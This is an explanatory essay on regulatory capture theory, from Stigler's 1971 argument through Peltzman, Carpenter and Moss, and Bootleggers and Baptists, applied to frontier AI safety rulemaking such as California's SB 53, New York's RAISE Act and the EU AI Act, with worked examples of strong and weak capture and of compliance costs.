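# Regulatory capture theories applied to frontier AI safety rulemaking

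## What regulatory capture is, and which AI safety rules it could affect

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. Scholars have applied the idea to railways, airlines, broadcasting, mines, banks and medicines. The economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In recent years, critics have alleged capture in the making of safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Some accuse the largest AI companies of wanting strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Others accuse the companies of keeping rules weak or preventing them altogether. Both groups use the word "capture", so it needs a fixed meaning before anyone can weigh their accusations. "Rulemaking" also needs a broad definition, because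 much of what governs these systems lies outside agency regulation, including statutes, codes of practice and the testing habits of government institutes.

### The two parts of the definition

The definition above follows *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which builds on earlier social science. Capture requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and evidence that the industry brought it about by influencing policymakers. The definition therefore excludes a bad law that no company worked for, which is a policy failure, and hard lobbying that achieves nothing, which is only an attempt to influence policy.

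Wei and colleagues look for captured outcomes in a rule's content, its enforcement, and the institutions behind it. The rule might be too weak to protect anyone, or so costly that only established firms can comply. Regulators might make an exception for one company when they enforce it. The agency might lack the money to act, or a poor federal policy might displace state policies.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. They count regulation as captured only if it is diverted "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This excludes single bad decisions and cases where an industry benefits from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or a mistake. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition will miss some real cases, since companies' efforts to win over regulators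 are often hard to document, but they think observers currently find capture far too often.

Intent alone doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

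Whether a frontier AI rule counts as captured can depend on the definition. Carpenter and Moss require repeated diversion, which a critic could hardly show yet for California's main frontier AI law, because it took effect only in January 2026. Under their definition, a charge of capture against that law would have to wait for years. Under the two-part definition, a single statute can count as capture. That definition also leaves more room for influence that nobody planned, such as an official's deference to high-status people they happen to know. Carpenter and Moss would call that a shift in the intellectual climate, unless firms had set out to produce it for their own benefit.

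Anyone who alleges capture needs an account of the public interest, and most accusations lack a well-developed one. Engstrom (2013) notes that the standard definition of capture presupposes such an account, so arguments about capture depend on the difficult question of what policy would have looked like if it had served the public. Some would answer by pointing to the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others by adding up costs and benefits as welfare economists do. Without choosing between these approaches, Carpenter and Moss ask the accuser to state a "defeasible" account, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.

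Carpenter suggests on ProMarket that capture can be measured in practice by how far industry pressure moves an agency from the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. This works for an agency that applies an old law. It helps little with frontier AI, where people often disagree about what the statute should contain. In 17 interviews with policy experts, Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for regulation.

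Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, doubts that careful definitions will make people use the term more carefully. He thinks the word is useful in politics because it lets accusers make a policy's defenders look like tools of special interests without showing why the policy fails the public. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, offers some evidence for this suspicion. She studied 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration and found that interest groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when she gave them a common definition. She had hypothesized that the groups that lost would be more likely to say it was. Wallach's criticism is fair when accusers skip the first part of the definition, but it is much weaker when they explain what the public lost and why that counts as a loss.

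### Things that look like capture

Lobbying is the most common of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and similar companies raised concerns about SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it anyway in September 2025. Failed opposition does not produce a captured outcome. The loss of third-party audit provisions is a better candidate for capture. They were part of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed because of objections from the tech industry, and they did not survive into SB 53. Anyone who calls this capture still has to show that the public is worse off without the audits and that pressure from the companies removed them, rather than, say, doubts about whether competent auditors existed.

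Expert advice is harder to separate from capture, because developers know things about their models that officials do not, and a regulator who refused to listen would write worse rules. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. It argued to governments that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection, and listed licences for frontier models among the options. Offering that advice is participation in policy, but it would become part of a case for capture if a legislature adopted licensing under the companies' influence and the scheme then hurt the public, for instance by shutting out safe competitors.

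Regulators also make honest mistakes. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting, and later writers treated the decision as a model case of established stations keeping rivals out. Wallach recounts that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record and found much wider opposition to expansion. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. If the commission was wrong, many others made the same mistake.

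Even when regulators commit misconduct, their agency's policy may have another cause. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some officials of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, took bribes and excessive gifts from the firms they regulated. But Christopher Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind the agency's decision to put energy production first.

The last confusion concerns rules that benefit both firms and the public. US workplace limits on cotton dust protect textile workers' lungs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms stopped pressing for changes once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American policy, or public support for the limits could also explain why the firms stopped. A firm's gain from a rule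 is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show whether the public lost anything.

Some cases remain hard even with these distinctions. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research organisation, lists the lack of clear ethical norms for when influence becomes "undue" as one obstacle to studying capture. The two-part definition avoids some of this difficulty because its first test is whether the public lost. If it did not, the manner of the influence may still be improper, but it is not capture.

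### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss grade capture by how much the public loses. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation, or replaced both the policy and the agency.

Let N be the public's net benefit, relative to no regulation, from the rule officials actually made, and N* the net benefit from the rule they would have made without the industry's influence. Capture is weak when 0 < N < N*, and strong when N < 0. Suppose a duty to report accidents would prevent harm worth 100 and cost 20, so that N* = 80. If companies win exemptions that halve the harm prevented, N falls to 50 − 20 = 30, and the capture is weak. If they instead win conditions that drive out useful competitors and raise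 the duty's cost to 130, N falls to 100 − 130 = −30, and the capture is strong.

The distinction between strong and weak capture matters because people who find capture often demand deregulation, which is the right remedy only when capture is strong. When capture is weak, deregulation would give up the remaining benefit of 30 because capture had taken away 50. Carpenter and Moss suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere, and that strong capture is much rarer than the older theory held.

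The 2014 scale measures the public's loss rather than the industry's control, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry can still count as weakly captured if it does some good. Carpenter's later essay on ProMarket instead calls capture strong when industry in effect crafts and carries out the policy. This difference matters for laws that let companies write their own safety rules, as several AI laws do. Such a law looks strongly captured from the start under the essay's definition. Under the 2014 definition, the answer depends on whether the public is better off with the law, which is the more informative question.

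Industry may also succeed in preventing any rule at all. Capture that weakens, delays or blocks rules is called corrosive capture. When it blocks a rule completely, N is zero and the public loses all of N*. There is then no rule to repeal, so the remedy is to make the missing one.

### The documents and tests that AI safety rules rely on

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a law and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first approximation. California's SB 53 uses this measure. It covers anyone who trains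 a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Most of these rules rely on a chain of reasoning that developers themselves worked out. It starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the model. One threat model might describe a person without scientific training who asks an AI system how to obtain, grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to judge its risk. For this threat model, it might consist of laboratory troubleshooting questions, or a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such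 as the point at which the model gives a novice substantial help. A safety framework is a published document in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

An error early in the chain affects every later step. If the threat model considers only novices, nobody will test how much the system helps a trained biologist, and the results may look reassuring largely because the tests left out that risk.

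### Who writes the rules and who checks them

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework but lets each developer decide what its framework promises. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main terms. The framework must describe how the developer assesses risk thresholds, applies safeguards and incorporates national and international standards. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

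Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the arrangement. They argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, that technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and that a law that generates evidence makes it easier to write better laws later, provided that government can verify what the companies claim. They also say that California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on verification. If the state can only read what companies send, its decisions will be determined by the companies' information.

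New York and Illinois have followed California with their own AI laws. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order discourages state AI regulation, but an executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute.

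Two more California proposals concern the certification and auditing of AI. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. The table includes both bills for their design, and lists them as proposals rather than law in force.

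The newest federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its four layers are technical controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards.

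The European Union has gone furthest towards binding duties. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives providers one way to show they comply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Both depend on developers' cooperation for early access to models.

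| Rule or body | Who writes the requirement | Who checks | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | EU legislators | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | AI Office | Signing is voluntary; the Act binds regardless |
| California SB 53 | Legislature sets the duty; developer writes its framework | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | Yes |
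| California SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Private bodies that the state designates | The same private bodies | No; developers would choose whether to seek certification |
| California AB 1405 (2025 proposal) | Legislature | State agency that enrols auditors | Would bind auditors, not developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature sets the duty; developer writes its framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
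| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature sets the duty; developer writes its framework | State authorities, from frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
| White House Accord | Signatories, who will set standards together | Company team, external auditor and board committee | No |
| CAISI | CAISI, for its own tests | CAISI, by agreement with developers | No |
| UK AISI | UK AISI, for its own tests | UK AISI, by agreement with developers | No |

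The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Routes by which capture could happen

Wei and colleagues distinguish influence on policymakers from influence on the academics, journalists and private auditors policymakers listen to. Several routes of influence matter most for the rules in the table.

Economic capture works through material interest, which can lead a company to support or oppose regulation. A large developer may welcome a costly requirement because it creates an entry barrier, a cost that new competitors must meet before they can trade. The same developer may spend money on lobbying and elections to weaken, delay or stop a rule.

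Industry can also gain influence through the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates, because an official may have a future employer in mind. In cultural capture, officials come to trust an industry's judgement because they identify with people in it, share friends with them or admire the industry, even if they don't expect to work there.

Information capture occurs when a company shapes what officials know. The company can set the agenda, select which results to release, or send more material than a small office can read. The route most specific to AI safety is testing. An institute that takes its evaluations and threat models from developers may adopt the industry's view of the problem as its own, which is called cognitive capture. It may then look for danger only where the developers have already looked.

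## Stigler's theory that industries acquire their own regulation

The classic statement of economic capture is a 1971 article by George Stigler of the University of Chicago. At the time, most economists saw regulation as a remedy for market failures such as monopoly and pollution. Stigler had reason to doubt this because he and Claire Friedland had studied electricity regulation and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays on the article, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace it to the question this result raised: why does regulation exist and last if it fails at its stated purpose?

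Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product that industries demand and political parties supply in exchange for political support. He acknowledged that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industries they covered, but he regarded them as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

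### What an industry can want from the state

The state can coerce people in ways that even its most powerful citizens cannot. It can tax firms and households and direct their actions without their consent. Stigler listed four benefits that an industry can seek from this coercive power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is a subsidy. US domestic airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. An industry can also ask the state to require newcomers to get permission to compete. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed interstate trucking and bus companies fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1967, even though the freight that licensed truckers hauled grew immensely.

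Industries also want the state to suppress substitutes and support complements, the products people use alongside the industry's own. In Stigler's example, butter producers want margarine suppressed and bread encouraged. Finally, industries want an official body to hold prices up, because existing firms may undercut one another even when newcomers cannot enter. A trucking company with one licence could keep adding trucks, so without price control, competition among licensed companies would have eroded the profits that the licences protected.

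Stigler thought entry control was the most attractive of the four. He hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power would seek it. One of his examples came from a former student, Sam Peltzman, who had found that federal deposit insurance reduced the number of new banks because, in practice, nobody could open a bank without it. Stigler's article puts the reduction at 60 percent. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Peltzman's recollection that Stigler, who still believed at the time that regulation had little effect of any kind, at first told him to come back in six months "with the right answer".

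The oil import quotas of 1959 show why an industry might prefer such controls to money. Stigler put their cost to Americans at $5 billion or more a year. On his figures, the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would also have protected domestic supply, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

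Stigler's explanation was that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Suppose ten refiners split a subsidy of $100 million, and each receives $10 million. If the money draws in ten more refiners, each receives $5 million, and half the subsidy the original ten lobbied for goes to their new rivals. Leading universities had this problem with federal research funds, because they had found no way to exclude other universities. An industry should therefore prefer cash only when its supply is inelastic, meaning that higher returns bring in little extra output.

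Some industries have little to gain from the state apart from money. Nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants, and bus companies cannot stop people from sharing cars. Fixing the prices of used cars is impractical because their quality varies.

### Why a small industry can defeat a large public

Because regulation of this kind costs the rest of the community more than the industry gains, Stigler accepted that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. But voters almost never decide on a single policy. A referendum requires everyone to decide at the same time, which is far too expensive to repeat for every question, so voters elect representatives and give them wide discretion.

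Voting also gives the same weight to people with very different stakes. In the transport market, a large shipper "votes" many times a day by choosing rail or road, while someone who never travels does not vote at all. In an election each has one vote, and neither has much reason to study transport policy. Divided among the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion a year came to about $25 each. Learning how the quotas worked could easily have taken a voter time and trouble worth more than that, with almost no chance of changing them. On ProMarket, Peltzman connects this part of the argument to the political economist Anthony Downs, who called such voters "rationally ignorant".

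Even people who know what they are losing may fail to organise. The economist Mancur Olson had explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so each member does better by letting others contribute. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It is weaker in a small group, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit.

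Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would bring ten equal firms $50 million in total. Each firm would gain $5 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Suppose also that the resulting rule would cost 50 million consumers a total of $60 million. The consumers would lose more than the firms gain, but each would lose only $1.20, so none of them will pay for a counter-campaign.

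Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He suggested that more concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, but offered this only as a plausible conjecture. He also noted that nobody had yet tested one of Olson's explanations, that lobbying organisations overcome free riding by selling their members useful services.

Politicians have their own reasons to grant industries favours. A representative who refuses ten large industries gives each a strong motive to elect someone else, while the people who gain from the refusals barely notice. Stigler argued that no one could hold office with only the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

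Stigler argued that an industry seeking regulation must give a political party the two things the party needs, votes and resources. Resources include campaign contributions, jobs for party workers, and the time of a businessman who heads a fund-raising committee. To win votes, the industry pays for campaigns that rally supporters and scatter opponents. Stigler also guessed that legislative leaders receive much of their reward outside politics. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can give a congressman's law firm legitimate business, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

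Competition between parties limits what they can demand from an industry, which can support the opposition if the governing party asks too much. The costs of a campaign also exclude the smallest industries, unless they have a special advantage such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district.

### The evidence from trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on the conflict between railroads and trucking. In the 1920s and early 1930s trucks began to take freight from the railroads, and by the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. The railroads' influence was plain in some of these limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

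For the other states Stigler looked for statistical traces of influence. He used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others constant. The outcome was the state's weight limit in 1932–33, and he chose three factors to represent the interested parties:

- **Farm trucks**, measured as trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers. Farmers with trucks would press for higher limits.
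- **Average length of rail haul.** Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to oppose them.
- **Road quality**, measured as the share of state highways with a high-grade surface. The public would worry less about damage if the roads were strong.

Stigler ran separate regressions for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. The three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks (48 states, R² = 0.502) and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks (46 states, R² = 0.243). The six-wheel regression excluded Texas and Louisiana because their payload limits could not be converted into total weights. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks.

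Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but this is true only for four-wheel trucks, not for six-wheel trucks. With 46 states, a factor's t-value (its estimated effect divided by the standard error) must reach about 2.02 to be significant at the conventional 5 percent level. In the six-wheel equation, the t-value is 2.97 for rail haul, 2.01 for farm trucks and 1.15 for road quality, so farm trucks are borderline and road quality clearly fails. The mistake does limited harm to his theory, because road quality represented the general public's interest and rail haul is significant in both equations.

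A bigger problem is that the railroad result may not show railroad influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report an alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Rail hauls are longer in thinly populated states. Heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might allow them. Population density could therefore produce the same correlation without any pressure from railroads, and Stigler did not control for it.

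His other test concerned occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without a licence and so keeps newcomers out. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members, and hence more votes, or if more of its members lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. He examined 11 occupations, from barbers to embalmers. By his count, nine of the 22 estimated effects were significant, all in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration mattered but occupation size did not.

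Stigler also found that members of licensed professions earned more than members of unlicensed ones and were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing their employees. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that a public-interest account could explain the licensing results too. If licences protect customers who cannot judge quality, it would make sense for states to introduce them first where many people buy and sell the service.

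Neither test separates industry influence from the public interest. The legal scholar Richard Posner reached a similar verdict in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974). He called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

### Limits on what the industry obtains

Stigler did not think that politics would give an industry everything a cartel could want. One of the three limits he described is that politics shifts power within the industry toward small firms, which have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output. In the second half of 1959, for example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An industry that minimised its costs would not have divided the quotas this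 way.

Legal procedure is also expensive. A study Stigler cited found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the delays and administrative costs of federal review. The last limit is that politics gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's decisions. Railroads could not freely abandon unprofitable lines because the towns along them objected. The government spread television channels over many small communities, although a different allocation would have earned broadcasters more.

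Peltzman turned this idea of limits into a mathematical model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), in which a politician sets an industry's price to win as much support as possible. He later wrote in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) that this school of thought assumes politicians are self-interested maximisers like everyone else.

Let p be the price, π the industry's profit and M the politician's support, so that M = M(p, π). Support falls when the price rises, because consumers object (∂M/∂p < 0). It rises with profit, because the industry is grateful (∂M/∂π > 0). Profit itself depends on the price. It is zero at the competitive price, rises as the price goes up, and peaks at the monopoly price. Support is greatest where

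∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) · (dπ/dp) = 0.

The first term is the support the politician loses among consumers by raising the price slightly. The second is the support gained from the industry, which equals the extra profit multiplied by the support each unit of profit brings. The politician raises the price until the loss cancels the gain.

This rules out the monopoly price. At that price, a small change barely affects profit (dπ/dp = 0), so the politician can lower it slightly and please consumers at almost no cost to the industry. The competitive price is equally unlikely if the industry has much influence, because a small increase from there adds a lot of profit, so the politician chooses a price between the two.

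A simple example shows the size of the compromise. Suppose consumers buy 10 − p units at price p and each unit costs 2 to make, so that profit is π = (p − 2)(10 − p). The competitive price is then 2 and the monopoly price is 6. If the politician's support equals 20 + π − 4p, it is 12 at both of these prices and peaks at 16 when the price is 4. If consumers become better organised, so that the support lost to higher prices rises from 4p to 6p, the politician's best price falls to 3.

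The model also shows that regulation's effect on the public depends on how competitive the industry was beforehand, as well as on the industry's influence. If the industry was competitive, regulation raises the price from 2 to 4. This is strong capture, because the public would be better off without the regulation. If the industry was a monopoly, the same politician under the same pressures lowers the price from 6 to 4. This is weak capture, because consumers gain, but less than they would at a price of 2. Politicians have the most to gain from regulating industries whose price is far above or below the political optimum.

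Peltzman's model is more realistic than one in which an industry gets whatever regulation it wants, but it is harder to prove wrong. Nobody observes M directly, and almost any price between the two extremes can be explained after the fact by some balance of political strength. Testing the model therefore requires independent evidence of which groups were organised and how strongly they pushed.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

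Stigler and Peltzman say little about how a politician justifies a favour to an industry. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many already knew it. More surprisingly, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that he would succeed in removing them.

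*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to support them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support the laws because they profit when their legal competitors close for the day. Yandle thought such arrangements succeed most often when the "solution" to a widespread public concern also moves resources to a particular group.

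He added that regulators also try to make their own work easier and less risky. A uniform rule leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce, and they avoid trouble with legislators by considering the industries in the legislators' districts. This helps explain why an agency might choose an expensive rule even when its economists know of a cheaper one.

The idea spread widely, although Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory". Its main weakness is that almost any popular rule benefits some firm. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that Amazon may support a higher federal minimum wage because it would hurt smaller competitors more. That possible motive doesn't show whether Amazon's support changed anything. The Baptists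 might have won without the bootleggers, and their arguments for the rule might be right.

### Regulations that industries fought and lost

Stigler's phrase "as a rule" has attracted the most criticism, and counterexamples soon appeared. In the 1970s the United States introduced extensive rules on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products. These rules usually covered many industries at once, and Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist, says those industries "invariably resisted" them.

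Cass Sunstein, who ran the same White House office as Dudley from 2009 to 2012, gives later examples in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. Car companies strenuously opposed a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles, which the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Many electricity providers fought a 2015 rule on greenhouse gases from power plants. Sunstein calls Stigler's general claim "a kind of fairy tale" and says that officials adopted such rules because they thought the benefits exceeded the costs. He was one of those officials, so he is partly defending his own work when he describes their motives, but the industries' opposition can be confirmed without relying on his account.

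Carpenter, in the same collection, agrees that Stigler was largely wrong but thinks Sunstein's examples don't quite address Stigler's claim. Stigler was writing about whole systems that control who may enter a trade and what they may charge, and occupational licensing still fits his theory well. Medicines are a harder case for Stigler. The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the cost of entering the industry, but the established companies that stood to benefit most fought both laws fiercely.

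Stigler was willing to infer a regulation's purpose from its results. In a 1975 book he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By that method, the drug laws would look as if the large companies had arranged them. Carpenter also notes that Stigler considered only capture that restricts competition and overlooked corrosive capture, which weakens rules.

Deregulation posed a different difficulty for Stigler's theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the entry and price controls on airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications that, according to Stigler, incumbents had acquired and would defend. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that was considering more competition between railroads and trucks. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned its members and told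 them that truckers and their union were active in most congressional districts and that the plan had to die, which it did. By 1975 Ford was president and wanted a bill to deregulate transport within 18 months, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's old agenda.

Peltzman argues on ProMarket that deregulation came because the old system had become too expensive. Inflation made falling freight prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions of dollars to keep bankrupt railroads running. Yandle had made a similar argument in 1983. He expected demand for regulation to shift when technology, population, costs or public information changed. He pointed to rising fuel prices, which made the roundabout routes and empty return trips of regulated trucking more costly. These accounts are compatible with an economic theory of politics, but they explain deregulation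 after it happened, and Stigler's article gave no reason to expect it.

Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators, who need votes and campaign money, from agency officials, who usually need neither. His theory therefore can't fully explain how an industry's influence on a party becomes an agency's decision. They also object that he assumed that people act from narrow self-interest, although some enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission. In a later ProMarket essay, Coglianese adds that Stigler treated "the industry" as a single body even though firms often disagree about regulation, and that historians and political scientists had described much the same behaviour before him.

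Bad policy can also come from error. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the Lancieri and colleagues collection, thinks Stigler identified the most important single cause of bad regulation, but he lists ideology, ignorance and narrow official goals as others. These causes can combine, as when an organised interest defends a policy that began in ignorance. Between 1987 and 2017 the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Shleifer says that cities began sending fire crews to medical emergencies without good evidence that this saved lives. Firefighters' unions then defended the practice.

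Carrigan and Coglianese still defend the article, noting that Stigler wrote that his theory "does not mean that every large industry can get what it wants". He also treated influence as a matter of degree in his statistical tests, measuring how strict the weight limits were rather than looking only for outright bans. They read him as describing a general tendency and overstating it in his most famous sentence.

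### Peltzman's restatement

Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman proposed a narrower version of the theory that separated how regulation is created from how it operates. Industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation, partly because they have invested in learning to deal with the existing institutions. Once a regulation exists, however, the industry "usually plays a prominent role" in what the agency does. The public loses interest, while the companies keep sending lobbyists and information. Other groups can still win, but they too have to organise and apply pressure.

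This version fits the history better. Car makers opposed fuel-economy rules for years, then endorsed stricter ones alongside President Obama in 2009. Dudley says they wanted to avoid different standards in each state and to fend off foreign competitors. This version also allows for regulation that both protects the public and burdens small firms. According to Peltzman, as Conversable Economist summarises him, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

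The narrower claim lacks much of what made the original striking. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends. "A prominent role" is also a weak prediction, since almost any agency hears from the firms it regulates.

When an established agency favours large firms, their influence may not be the cause. Carpenter showed with a 2004 mathematical model that a neutral regulator that learns from experience will tend to treat older companies more favourably, because it has more data on them and is less uncertain about their products. He reports that this model fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's theory does. Both accounts predict an advantage for incumbents, so anyone alleging capture needs evidence of how the advantage arose.

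## Whether AI safety rules protect the largest developers from competitors

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean the kind that interested Stigler most, rules that keep newcomers out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down. Commentators on the right and the left and the head of a smaller AI company then made similar charges.

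In its usual form the charge combines four claims:

1. Safety rules carry fixed costs, which a developer must pay whatever its size.
2. These costs weigh most on new companies and on developers who publish their models for anyone to download.
3. The largest developers sought the rules or shaped them.
4. The public is worse off as a result.

### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

Much of what safety rules require costs about the same for any developer. A company has to write a safety framework, test each new model, employ people who understand the results, and be ready to report incidents. The cost depends mainly on how many models it trains and how capable they are, and hardly at all on how many customers it has. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the cost of an audit is easy for a large company to absorb but too much for a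 startup, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does.

Critics of safety rules argue that compliance costs favor the largest developers because those costs take a smaller share of their revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.02 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion and 5 percent at one that brings in $200 million, a share 250 times as large.

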